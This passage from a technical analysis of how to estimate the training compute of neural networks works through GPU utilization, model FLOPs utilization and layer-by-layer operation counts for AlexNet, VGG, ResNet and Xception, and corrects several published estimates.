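| 2016 | 6.83 | – |
| 2017 | 5.82 | 18.7 |
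| 2018 | 9.37 | 110 |
| 2019 | 67.9 | 420 |

Suppose a 2016 paper mentions 20 GPU-days on an unnamed GPU. At 40 percent utilization, the estimate is:

20 × 86,400 × 6.83 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP

The total should be 3.5 × 10^18 operations if the chip was a K40, or 6.5 × 10^18 if it was a P100, a new model that year. Either way, the imputed speed would be wrong by less than 40 percent, which is tolerable given that the utilization is also a guess.

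However, the averages come from only 35 publications spread over ten years. The 2012 value equals the speed OpenAI used for the GTX 580, the GPU used to train AlexNet, so it may represent a single type of card. The 2019 FP16 value is implausibly high for one chip. The V100 peaks at 125 teraFLOP/s and Google's TPU v3 at 123, and the 312-teraFLOP/s A100 did not come out until 2020. The average probably includes multi-chip boards recorded as single devices. Using it for a single V100 would make the estimate 3.4 times too high.

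### Image GPT

Image GPT is a 2020 OpenAI model that generates pictures one pixel at a time. OpenAI's blog post mentions that the large version was trained for "roughly 2500 V100-days". It gives no number format. Epoch AI assumes FP16 with tensor cores, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and chooses the low end of its usual 30 to 40 percent utilization because tensor cores are hard to use fully:

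2,500 × 86,400 s × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The 30 percent utilization is a guess. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on the same type of chip in the same year, achieved about 20 percent, which would lower the total to 5.4 × 10^21 operations. If the format was FP32, even 40 percent utilization would give only 1.3 × 10^21. The format therefore matters more here than the exact utilization, although Epoch AI's assumption about the format is sensible.

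### What utilization measures

The "GPU utilization" that monitoring software often displays is the wrong number for the formula. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high while the chip does little arithmetic because it is waiting for data from memory.

The number an estimator needs is usually called model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. Developers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. A reported MFU is therefore based on an operation count. Multiplying it by the number of chips, the training time and each chip's peak speed mostly recovers that count, so close agreement between this estimate and a direct operation count is weaker evidence than it seems.

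Hardware FLOPs utilization also includes recomputation, which can raise the count from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses the larger count in its widely cited utilization figures of 43 to 52 percent. It estimates how long 1,024 A100s would take to train a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Each chip performs 140 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the time is:

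8 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) / (1,024 × 140 × 10^12) ≈ 2.93 × 10^6 s, or 34 days

At their peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, the chips could perform 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. They would perform 45 percent of that maximum, or 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but only 34 percent of the maximum, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, would count as training compute. Using 45 percent in the formula would give a total one-third higher than the operation count.

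Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, made the same correction for three of the Megatron-LM runs and got 34 to 35 percent instead of 43 to 45. Their results are slightly too high because they count the comparisons between tokens as part of the model's work but calculate the time per step from a formula that omits them. Including the comparisons in both calculations gives about 33 percent for the 18-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's tutorial cites the original 43 to 52 percent without correction.

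Repeating operations can change the training time without changing the training compute. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a step of a 175-billion-parameter model took 18.13 seconds when the chips repeated the whole forward pass. It took 13.75 seconds with methods that included repeating only a small part that takes little compute. The faster version had an MFU of 51.4 percent and a hardware utilization of 52.8 percent. The step times imply that the slower version's MFU was about 39 percent. If someone assumed the same utilization for a full training run of each version, they would estimate 32 percent more training compute for the slower one, even though the two are equal.

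The gap appears in other runs too. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI hardware performance, cites 46.2 percent MFU and 57.8 percent hardware utilization for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* examined a run whose reported utilization rose from 26 to 33 percent once the developers counted the second forward pass. Counters built into the chips measured 34 percent.

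Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the right choice for a total comparable with an operation count. Using hardware FLOP utilization, which also counts recomputed operations, probably makes no difference for the earliest models, since the paper usually cited for recomputation dates from 2016.

### Evidence on utilization

OpenAI usually assumed 33 percent utilization for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs, based on its own experience. Epoch AI recommends 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks in its tutorial. In its own tests of image networks on single GPUs, utilization ranged from 30 to 75 percent. The tutorial also cites a guess from outside Epoch AI of 10 percent for people who don't optimize much and 25 percent for large projects that do.

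Measurements from large language models mostly fall within or below these ranges. Patterson and colleagues report per-chip training speeds for GPT-3 and four Google models. GPT-3 achieved 24.6 teraFLOP/s, which is 20 percent of the V100's peak. The tutorial cites this source for a figure of 25 percent, possibly because someone mistook 24.6 teraFLOP/s for a percentage.

Meta published enough about the language model LLaMA 65B to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, which could have performed 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. The implied utilization is 47 percent, or 49 percent if the operation count includes the comparisons between tokens, as Hagemann and colleagues do. The same calculation for Llama 2 70B, with the figures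 given earlier, gives 43 percent.

A more recent run was much less efficient. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open language model, gives 235,000 A100-hours for pre-training at an average utilization of 21 percent:

235,000 × 3,600 s × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This matches the report's total, which the developers also calculated from the measured speed. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would have estimated 1.06 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many.

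OpenAI's 2018 analysis gives both an operation count and the hardware for two older projects, which is enough to calculate their utilization. Baidu's speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 needed about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP by OpenAI's count. Its 16 GPUs could have performed at most 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP in the five days of training, so the implied utilization is 63 percent. For Google's Neural Architecture Search, the count is 1.9 × 10^21 and the maximum is 8.1 × 10^21, which gives 24 percent. Both percentages are approximate because the operation counts are rough.

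| Model | Year | Chips | Utilization, without repeated operations | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 16 Titan X | 63% (implied) | OpenAI |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 K40 | 24% (implied) | OpenAI |
| T5 | 2019 | 512 TPU v3 | 37% | Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100 | 20% | Patterson and colleagues |
| Switch Transformer | 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 28% | Patterson and colleagues |
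| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | *MLSYSIM* |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 49% | Hagemann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100 | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | A100 | 21% | *EngGPT2* |

Utilization in the table doesn't rise steadily over time. The developers who report it may be those who worked hardest to improve it, in which case typical utilization is lower than the reported values.

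### Whether recent figures fit older models

Most of the good measurements of utilization come from large language models trained since 2019, but the models whose compute needs reconstructing are often image networks and translation systems from 2012 to 2018. The older code probably had lower utilization.

Software has improved a great deal, even on the same chips. The Megatron-LM developers combined several small operations into single GPU programs that accessed memory less often, and this alone made training 11 to 19 percent faster. Two years later, Hagemann's group reached 60 percent utilization with a 65-billion-parameter model on A100s, compared with about 35 percent for a Megatron-LM model of similar size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the newer test lasted only ten steps and used 64 GPUs instead of 1,024, but the gap is large.

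Less developed methods also made it harder to divide the work among many chips. The Megatron-LM paper compares two ways of training a GPT-3-sized model on A100s. With 384 chips, they were almost equally fast, but with 1,536, one achieved 141 teraFLOP/s per chip and the other only 44, or 14 percent of the peak, even counting repeated operations. Utilization also depends on the size of the model, because large matrices keep a chip busier. In the same paper, it rose from 44 percent for the smallest model to 52 percent for the largest, and most models from before 2018 were far smaller than either.

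Justus and colleagues timed individual network layers on GPUs of that period. They argue that training time is not proportional to the number of operations, because loading data and other work besides floating-point arithmetic also take time, and the share of time they take varies between networks. If they are right, no single utilization figure can be accurate for every old model, even on the same chip.

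But in one respect, older chips were easier to run near their peak speed. By their specifications, a K40 could perform about 18 FLOP in FP32 for every byte it read from memory, and a V100 about 17. With its tensor cores, the V100 could perform 139, so a program had to do eight times as much arithmetic with each byte to reach the peak. An old FP32 program might therefore have achieved a large share of a much lower peak. Patterson and colleagues measured 6.7 teraFLOP/s for a Transformer on P100s, which is 35 percent of the 19-teraFLOP/s FP16 peak they cite but 72 percent of the FP32 peak of 9.3.

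OpenAI's 33 percent is a reasonable middle value for a model from 2012 to 2018, but the true figure could be well above or below it. If it was 20 percent, as for GPT-3, the estimate would be 1.65 times the true total. If it was 63 percent, as for Deep Speech 2, the estimate would be about half the true total. OpenAI warned that the method "can easily be off by a factor of 2".

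## AlexNet (2012): two estimates that agree

AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and won the 2012 edition of ImageNet's annual image classification contest by a wide margin. In their paper, they describe every layer of the network and report training it for about 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. These details are enough to estimate the training compute both by counting operations and from hardware time.

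### Counting the multiply-adds

The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its input is a 224 × 224 crop of a color photograph. (The developers chose the crops at random and mirrored some of them, but the network still processed one crop per photograph in each epoch, so this doesn't change the count.)

Each GPU had only 3 GB of memory, so the developers split the filters evenly between the two GPUs. In the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers, a filter covers only the channels produced on its own GPU. For example, the first layer produces 96 channels, but each filter in the second layer covers only 48 of them. This halves the arithmetic in those three layers.

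The number of filter positions in the first layer needs some interpretation. An 11 × 11 filter that moves four points at a time fits in 54 positions across a 224-point picture. With a border of zeros two points wide, it fits in 55, which is the number in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017). After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which shrinks the grid from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27, then 13 × 13, then 6 × 6. The first fully connected layer therefore has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 inputs.

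| Layer | Multiply-adds for one image | Millions | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11² × 3 × 96 × 55² | 105.4 | 0.03 |
| Convolution 2 (split) | 5² × 48 × 256 × 27² | 223.9 | 0.31 |
| Convolution 3 | 3² × 256 × 384 × 13² | 149.5 | 0.88 |
| Convolution 4 (split) | 3² × 192 × 384 × 13² | 112.1 | 0.66 |
| Convolution 5 (split) | 3² × 192 × 256 × 13² | 74.8 | 0.44 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
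| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Total | | 724 | 61 |

*Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) also gives 724 million multiply-adds. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) lists the FLOP for each layer, and its figures are twice those in the table, apart from rounding. The count leaves out minor operations such as two normalization steps, which add 1 percent to the forward pass (about 15 million FLOP, according to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*).

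The split between the GPUs is easy to miss. If every filter covered all the channels, the forward pass would take 1.14 billion multiply-adds, 57 percent more. The number of parameters shows that the split belongs in the count. The weights in the table, plus one constant for each filter or output, add up to 60,965,224, exactly the number of parameters in a downloadable copy of AlexNet. Without the split, the total would be about 62.4 million.

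The convolutional layers have 4 percent of the weights but account for 92 percent of the arithmetic, so counting six FLOP per parameter for each image would give a total 12 times too low.

### OpenAI's two estimates

OpenAI used AlexNet to illustrate both methods. Its operation count, with 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, is:

(1.2 × 10^6) × 90 × (0.75 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

The printed numbers multiply to 4.86 × 10^17. The published result instead fits 0.725 billion multiply-adds, almost the same as the 0.724 billion in the table. OpenAI probably calculated with the more exact figure and printed a rounded one.

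The hardware-time estimate uses 5.5 days, the middle of the reported range, which is 475,200 seconds:

2 × (1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 475,200 s × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The second estimate is about 6 percent higher than the first, but small choices in either calculation can change the result by about as much. Hernandez and Brown put the ImageNet training set at 1.28 million images, and using their number raises the operation count by 7 percent, to 5.0 × 10^17. Accounting for the first layer's backward pass, which needs less computation, lowers the count by 5 percent. Assuming five or six days of training instead of 5.5 lowers or raises the hardware estimate by 9 percent. Elsewhere in its analysis, OpenAI uses a peak speed of 1.54 teraFLOP/s for the same GPU, which would lower the hardware estimate by 3 percent.

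*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, rounds the forward pass to a billion multiply-adds and gets a higher figure, 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The rounding adds 38 percent, but the estimate is still good enough for an order of magnitude.

### How much the agreement proves

At peak speed, the two GPUs could have performed 1.50 × 10^18 FLOP in 5.5 days. OpenAI's operation count is 31 percent of that, or 29 to 34 percent across the reported range of training times. This implied utilization is the main result of the comparison. The two totals agree closely because OpenAI happened to assume a similar utilization, 33 percent, in its hardware-time estimate. That estimate would have been 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP at 20 percent utilization and 9.5 × 10^17 at 63 percent.

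The comparison rules out very large errors, but it doesn't reveal some of the most common mistakes. Counting each multiply-add as one FLOP would give an implied utilization of 16 percent, and overlooking the split between the GPUs would give 49 percent, neither of which looks wrong on its own. The layer-by-layer count is better evidence for the total because several sources agree on it and it reproduces the exact number of parameters.

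Nor does the agreement show that 33 percent is a safe assumption for other training runs, even of the same network. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, trained a slightly changed AlexNet for 90 epochs on a single K20 GPU in 98 hours. He compared this with the work of Yadan and colleagues (2013), whose code took 227 hours for 90 epochs on a GeForce Titan, a faster GPU. Han and colleagues mention a training time of 75 hours on a Titan X, without the number of epochs. If that was also 90, the runs compare as follows:

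| Training run | GPU | Peak speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | Hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2012 | 2 GTX 580 | 1.58 | 132 | 31% |
| Yadan and colleagues, 2013 | 1 Titan | 4.5 | 227 | 13% |
| Krizhevsky, 2014 | 1 K20 | 3.5 | 98 | 37% |
| Han and colleagues, 2015 | 1 Titan X | 6 | 75 | 29% |

An estimate based only on the 2013 run's hardware and training time, assuming 33 percent utilization, would have been 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 2.6 times the operation count. Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code for the original AlexNet, and it was evidently much faster than some of the alternatives. The usual utilization assumption works well for AlexNet partly because he was unusually good at programming GPUs.

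### Why Hernandez and Brown have a lower figure

Hernandez and Brown list the training compute of their retrained AlexNet as 266.1, in a results column headed "teraflop/s-days". One teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, so this would be 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 15 times what the two original GPUs could have done at peak speed.

The unit in the heading is wrong. The same row gives 90 epochs and 0.77 gigaflops per image, and a note below the table gives 1.28 million images per epoch. With the usual factor of three, the total is:

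90 × (0.77 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 3 ≈ 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP

This is 266 petaFLOP, a quantity of operations. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^16 gives 3.1 teraflop/s-days, the figure for AlexNet in OpenAI's blog post about the study. The post's figures for GoogLeNet and EfficientNet also match the table if the table's entries are read as petaFLOP, so the whole column appears to be mislabeled. The formula printed below the table also mistakenly omits the factor of three that the results include, so following it would give 89 petaFLOP for AlexNet.

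With the unit corrected, the total is still only 57 percent of OpenAI's 2018 operation count, even though Hernandez worked on both analyses. The main reason is that OpenAI counted a multiply-add as two operations, while Hernandez and Brown counted the operations per image with THOP, a software library that counts it as one. *pytorch count flops* (2019) doubles THOP's results for this reason when comparing them with counters built into a processor. THOP's documentation has not always made the convention clear. PyPI's *pytorch-OpCounter* page, from an earlier release, labels the results "FLOPs", while a later version reproduced by Ecosyste.ms labels them "MACs", short for multiply-accumulates, another name for multiply-adds.

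Hernandez and Brown checked THOP against other methods for several models. For MobileNet, THOP gave 0.58 billion and the original paper 0.57 billion. But the MobileNet paper, like THOP, counts multiply-adds, so the two figures could agree without either being a true FLOP count. The missing factor of two also affects the other image networks in the table, but it largely cancels out of the 44-fold efficiency gain because that gain is a ratio.

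Doubling the AlexNet total gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which is slightly too high because 0.77 billion is not a pure count of multiply-adds either. The earlier THOP release gave 0.71 billion for the same model, and Sovrasov (2018), in *ptflops*, another counting program, gets 0.71 or 0.72 billion depending on the method. A script on Hugging Face that resembles THOP suggests an explanation. It counts each multiply-add once in convolutional layers but twice in fully connected ones. For the version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown used, that would be 656 million + 2 × 58.6 million = 773 million, or 0.77 billion. If THOP did the same, the correct number of multiply-adds is 0.714 billion, and the total should be:

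90 × (0.714 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

This is 1.86 times the published figure. It is within 6 percent of OpenAI's operation count, and most of the remaining difference comes from using 1.28 million images instead of 1.2 million.

### The common re-implementation

They trained the version that comes with PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. According to PyTorch's *AlexNet* page, this version follows Krizhevsky's 2014 design, which doesn't split the layers between two GPUs as the original did. Krizhevsky used fewer filters in some layers to keep the network about the same size without the split. The resulting network has 0.2 percent more parameters than the original and, by the layer formulas, needs 1.4 percent fewer multiply-adds.

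However, a footnote in Krizhevsky's paper probably misprints the number of filters in this version's fourth convolutional layer, which could easily lead to a wrong count. It lists 64, 192, 384, 384 and 256 filters for the five convolutional layers, which would give 1.4 percent more parameters than the original and 0.84 billion multiply-adds. With 256 filters in the fourth layer instead of 384, the calculation gives 61,100,840 parameters and 0.714 billion multiply-adds, the same as in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*. That parameter count also matches Krizhevsky's own figure of 0.2 percent more than the original.

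The two versions may not learn equally well, though their compute is nearly the same. Hernandez and Brown believed the re-implementation started from better-chosen initial weights. In their run, the network's five best guesses included the correct category for 79.0 percent of the test images, compared with 83.0 percent in the original paper, but they weren't sure the original developers had measured accuracy the same way.

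## VGG, ResNet and Xception (2014–2016): missing epochs, batch sizes and image processing

The AlexNet paper reports the number of epochs, but many later papers on image networks give only some of the figures needed to count training operations. For ResNet, a single division gives the missing number. For Xception, finding it requires a second paper from the same company, and the result suggests that OpenAI's published total for the model's training compute is about nine times too high.

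### ResNet: epochs from steps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, described image classifiers with up to 152 layers, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers. OpenAI used the 152-layer version to illustrate operation counting:

(11.4 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP

The 128 epochs follow from the number of steps. He and colleagues trained their networks for up to 600,000 steps with batches of 256:

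600,000 × 256 = 153.6 million images

Dividing the total of 153.6 million training images processed by a dataset size of 1.2 million gives 128 epochs. The paper puts the training set at 1.28 million images, which gives 120 epochs. Both pairs multiply to the same total, but combining 1.28 million images with 128 epochs would give 163.8 million, which is 7 percent too many. When a paper gives the number of steps and the batch size, it's safer to multiply those and leave epochs out of the calculation.

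The compute per image is well established. He and colleagues give it as 11.3 billion "FLOPs", which they define as multiply-adds, and adding up the layers in their description gives 11.28 billion. Their figure gives a total of 1.04 × 10^19 FLOP. The true total could be lower, because they report training for "up to" 600,000 steps and a particular network may have stopped earlier.

This total is for a single ResNet. The 3.57 percent error rate that won the 2015 ImageNet contest came from combining the predictions of several networks, so it shouldn't be paired with this total.

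### VGG: two routes and a printing error

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a series of networks with 11 to 19 layers at the University of Oxford, now known as VGG. They report 370,000 steps with batches of 256, and they also give the number of epochs, 74. OpenAI's operation count is:

(1.2 × 10^6) × 74 × (16 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 ≈ 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP

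This calculation mixes two dataset sizes. The steps and batch size give 94.7 million images, which is 74 epochs of 1.28 million. Using 1.2 million images per epoch gives only 88.8 million, which is 6 percent too low.

The 16 billion multiply-adds fit the 16-layer version. All its convolutional filters are 3 × 3, and a pooling step halves the height and width of the grid after each group of layers:

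| Layers | Grid | Channels produced | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional | 224 × 224 | 64 | 1,936 |
| 2 convolutional | 112 × 112 | 128 | 2,775 |
| 3 convolutional | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4,624 |
| 3 convolutional | 28 × 28 | 512 | 4,624 |
| 3 convolutional | 14 × 14 | 512 | 1,387 |
| 3 fully connected | – | 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 | 124 |
| Total | | | 15,470 |

With 15.47 billion multiply-adds per image and 94.7 million images, the training compute is 8.8 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's figure is only 3 percent lower because rounding up the multiply-adds partly offset the missing images. The 19-layer version takes 19.6 billion multiply-adds per image, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

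The hardware-time estimate uses four Titan Black GPUs:

4 × (15 × 86,400 s) × (5.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.33 ≈ 8.7 × 10^18 FLOP

OpenAI listed these same factors but gave a result of 10,000 petaFLOP, or 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 15 percent more than their product. Simonyan and Zisserman report a training time of two to three weeks per network, depending on the architecture, and OpenAI probably calculated its result from the middle of that range, 17.5 days, as it did for AlexNet. That gives 1.02 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.118 petaflop/s-days, which rounds to the 0.12 that OpenAI printed.

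The implied utilization for the 16-layer network is 36 percent if training took two weeks and 24 percent if it took three. Both figures are believable for a well-run machine. Simonyan and Zisserman found that four GPUs trained 3.75 times as fast as one, so the GPUs lost only about 6 percent of their potential speed when they shared the work.

#### Which of the training runs count

Pre-training adds a larger uncertainty. VGG's developers first trained an 11-layer network, then used its first four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers to initialize the deeper networks. The 11-layer network takes 7.6 billion multiply-adds per image. If it also trained for 370,000 steps, it used 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which adds 49 percent to the total for the 16-layer network. Under Epoch AI's rules, this run belongs in the total because they count pre-trained models that developers used as components.

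The developers also trained some versions on enlarged photographs, starting from the weights of the ordinary version, and then adapted those versions to photographs of varying size. They don't report how long these extra stages took. If each was as long as the original run, the whole chain would have taken 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP, 3.5 times the simple count. The true figure is probably well below that, because a network that starts from trained weights usually needs fewer steps.

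### Xception: a total without epochs or a batch size

Chollet (2016), in *Deep Learning with Separable Convolutions*, introduced Xception, an image classifier from Google. OpenAI estimated its training compute only from the hardware:

60 × (30 × 86,400 s) × (8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.33 ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The 60 chips are NVIDIA K80s, and the 30 days were spent training on JFT, a private Google collection of 350 million photographs. Chollet also trained Xception on ImageNet, which took about three days on the same number of K80s. The same formula gives 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP for that run. OpenAI's total is for the JFT run, so pairing it with Xception's ImageNet accuracy overstates the compute tenfold, even if the assumed utilization is right.

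It probably isn't right. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), another Google paper, puts Xception at 8.38 billion multiply-adds for a 299 × 299 image, so training takes about 5.0 × 10^10 FLOP per image. JFT has 17,000 categories instead of 1,000, but the larger output layers add only about 1 percent. The number of images is harder to find, because Chollet reports 30 million steps on JFT but no batch size or number of epochs.

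Chollet probably used batches of 32 images, as a later Google project did. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a 101-layer ResNet on a version of JFT with 300 million images. Their recipe closely resembles Chollet's, with the same optimization method and the same initial learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update). The planned training lengths are also similar, since Sun and colleagues give a full schedule of 90 million steps, and Chollet's run completed 30 million steps in one month of an expected three or more.

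Sun and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.9 every 3 million steps. Chollet describes doing so every 3 million "samples", but he almost certainly meant steps. With batches of 32, a reduction every 3 million samples would mean 320 reductions in 30 million steps, leaving the learning rate more than 10^14 times smaller than at the start. The network would have stopped learning long before the end.

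The compute estimate also depends on whether a batch of 32 means 32 images in total or 32 on each GPU. Sun and colleagues used 50 GPUs that updated the weights independently, and they equate 36 million steps with four epochs. At 32 images per step, that is 1.15 billion images, or 3.8 passes through the data, which is close to the four epochs they report. If each step instead used 32 images on each of the 50 GPUs, the total would be 192 passes.

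If Chollet's steps were the same size, Xception processed 960 million images, or 2.7 epochs:

(9.6 × 10^8) × (8.38 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The chips could have performed 1.32 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days at peak speed. For other assumptions about the batch size, the results are:

| Images per step | Epochs of JFT | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.3% |
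| 32 | 2.7 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 3.7% |
| 58 | 5 | 8.8 × 10^19 | 6.7% |
| 117 | 10 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 13% |
| 289 | 25 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 33% |

OpenAI's total requires 25 epochs, two and a half times the full schedule of Sun and colleagues, even though Chollet stopped after about a third of the time he thought full training would need. OpenAI may have had unpublished information about Xception, but its published calculation uses its standard 33 percent utilization, so 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP is the better estimate.

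The ImageNet run was also slow. Chollet reports 28 steps per second, or 7.3 million steps in three days. A step can't have included 32 images on each of the 60 K80s, because that would have required more than five times their peak speed. If each GPU's batch of 32 counted as a separate step, the run covered 232 million images, or about 181 epochs. That would be 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which implies 9 percent utilization.

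### Whether the type of convolution explains the low utilization

Xception's unusual layers are an obvious possible explanation. An ordinary convolutional filter covers all the channels at once. Xception mostly uses separable convolutions, which apply a separate small filter to each channel (a depthwise convolution) and then combine the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution. With 3 × 3 filters and 700 channels in and out, an ordinary convolution takes 9 × 700 × 700 = 4.41 million multiply-adds at each position. The separable version takes 9 × 700 + 700 × 700 = 496,300, about one-ninth as many.

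Depthwise convolutions run far below a chip's peak speed because they do little arithmetic for each byte they move. Each output takes nine multiply-adds, or 18 FLOP. Even if the chip reads each input from memory only once, it moves one input and one output, or 8 bytes in FP32, for every 18 FLOP, which is 2.25 FLOP per byte. A K40, a GPU of the same generation as the K80, needed about 18 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, so memory bandwidth alone would limit such a layer to roughly 12 percent of peak speed. Early software for these layers may have been much slower still.

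But in the example above, the depthwise part accounts for only 1.3 percent of the multiply-adds. Even if it ran at 1 percent of peak speed and everything else ran at 33 percent, overall utilization would be 23 percent, far above the 4 percent implied for JFT.

Chollet's speed measurements support the same conclusion. Inception V3, an older Google network, ran at 31 steps per second and Xception at 28. He expected better code for depthwise convolutions to make Xception the faster network. However, Inception V3 takes 5.72 billion multiply-adds per image, and Xception takes 47 percent more. With equal batches, the chips therefore performed about 32 percent more FLOP per second on Xception than on Inception V3.

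The 101-layer ResNet of Sun and colleagues has no depthwise convolutions at all, and its utilization was just as low. It takes 7.6 billion multiply-adds for a 224 × 224 image, or about 13.5 billion at the 299 × 299 they used. For 36 million steps of 32 images, the total is 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Fifty K80s could have performed 2.2 × 10^21 in the two months of training, so the implied utilization is 4 percent. (If these papers counted each of a K80 card's two chips as one GPU, the percentages for both JFT runs double, to 7 or 8 percent.)

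The more likely cause is the way Google divided the work. In the JFT runs, each GPU processed its own small batch and updated the shared weights without waiting for the others. Sun and colleagues kept those weights on 17 separate servers. The final layer alone had about 37 million weights, so at 32 bits per number, a GPU had to fetch 150 MB and send back another 150 MB for it at every step. Each GPU averaged seven seconds per step, although the arithmetic would have taken about one second at 33 percent utilization. Slow data loading could have produced the same delay, and neither paper reports the measurements needed to distinguish the two causes.

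In its documentation, Epoch AI classes an estimate as accurate to within a factor of three if the estimator had to assume only the utilization. Epoch AI bases this margin on a typical utilization range of 30 to 50 percent for language models. The margin looks too narrow for image networks that Google trained on dozens of GPUs in 2016.

### Crops, image size and repeated views

Data augmentation alters the training images, for example by cropping them at random, so that the network trains on varied versions of them. It doesn't change the operation count if the network processes one version of each image per epoch, as AlexNet did. AlexNet's developers wrote that random crops and mirror images made their training set 2,048 times larger (32 × 32 crop positions, times two for mirroring), but most of those versions never reached the network. Multiplying OpenAI's AlexNet count by 2,048 would give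 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 640 times what the two GPUs could have done at peak speed.

VGG's developers state that they used one crop per image per step. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a guide to recording the data behind past models, likewise counts the images in the dataset. It lists 1.28 million for ResNet, which also trained on random crops.

Image size changes the operation count. A convolutional layer applies its filters at H' × W' positions, so doubling the height and width of the input roughly quadruples the layer's operations. Going from 224 × 224 to 299 × 299 multiplies the operations by (299/224)² ≈ 1.78, which is why the ResNet figure above rose from 7.6 to 13.5 billion. The rule is approximate because grid sizes round to whole numbers, and it doesn't apply to the fully connected layers.

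Training compute depends on the size of the crop that enters the network. Simonyan and Zisserman rescaled some photographs so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, but still trained on 224 × 224 crops. Using 384 in the calculation would almost triple the estimate. Published operation counts can also lead to overestimates, because they may refer to the images used in testing. If developers trained a network on 224 × 224 crops and tested it at 320 × 320, the count for the larger size would be about twice the count for the training crops.

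If the network processes several versions of an image in the same epoch, each version requires a full forward and backward pass. Some training methods run two altered copies of every image through the network and compare the results, which doubles the compute per image. Anyone estimating the compute then has to find out whether the reported batch size is the number of images or the number of copies.

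Crops used in testing don't belong in the training total. Kaiming He and colleagues averaged ResNet's predictions over ten crops per image in some tests, and Simonyan and Zisserman tried 150 with VGG. Developers often measure accuracy during training, but this requires only forward passes. Running ImageNet's 50,000 validation images once per epoch, with one crop each, adds 1.3 percent to the arithmetic of training on 1.28 million images, and estimators normally leave it out.

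Some operation counts also omit parts of a network that are used only during training. Inception V3, for instance, has an optional side branch that makes an extra prediction from an intermediate layer to help train the earlier layers. Chollet left this branch out of his comparison, but a compute estimate for a version trained with it should include the branch's operations.

### When the paper has no training schedule

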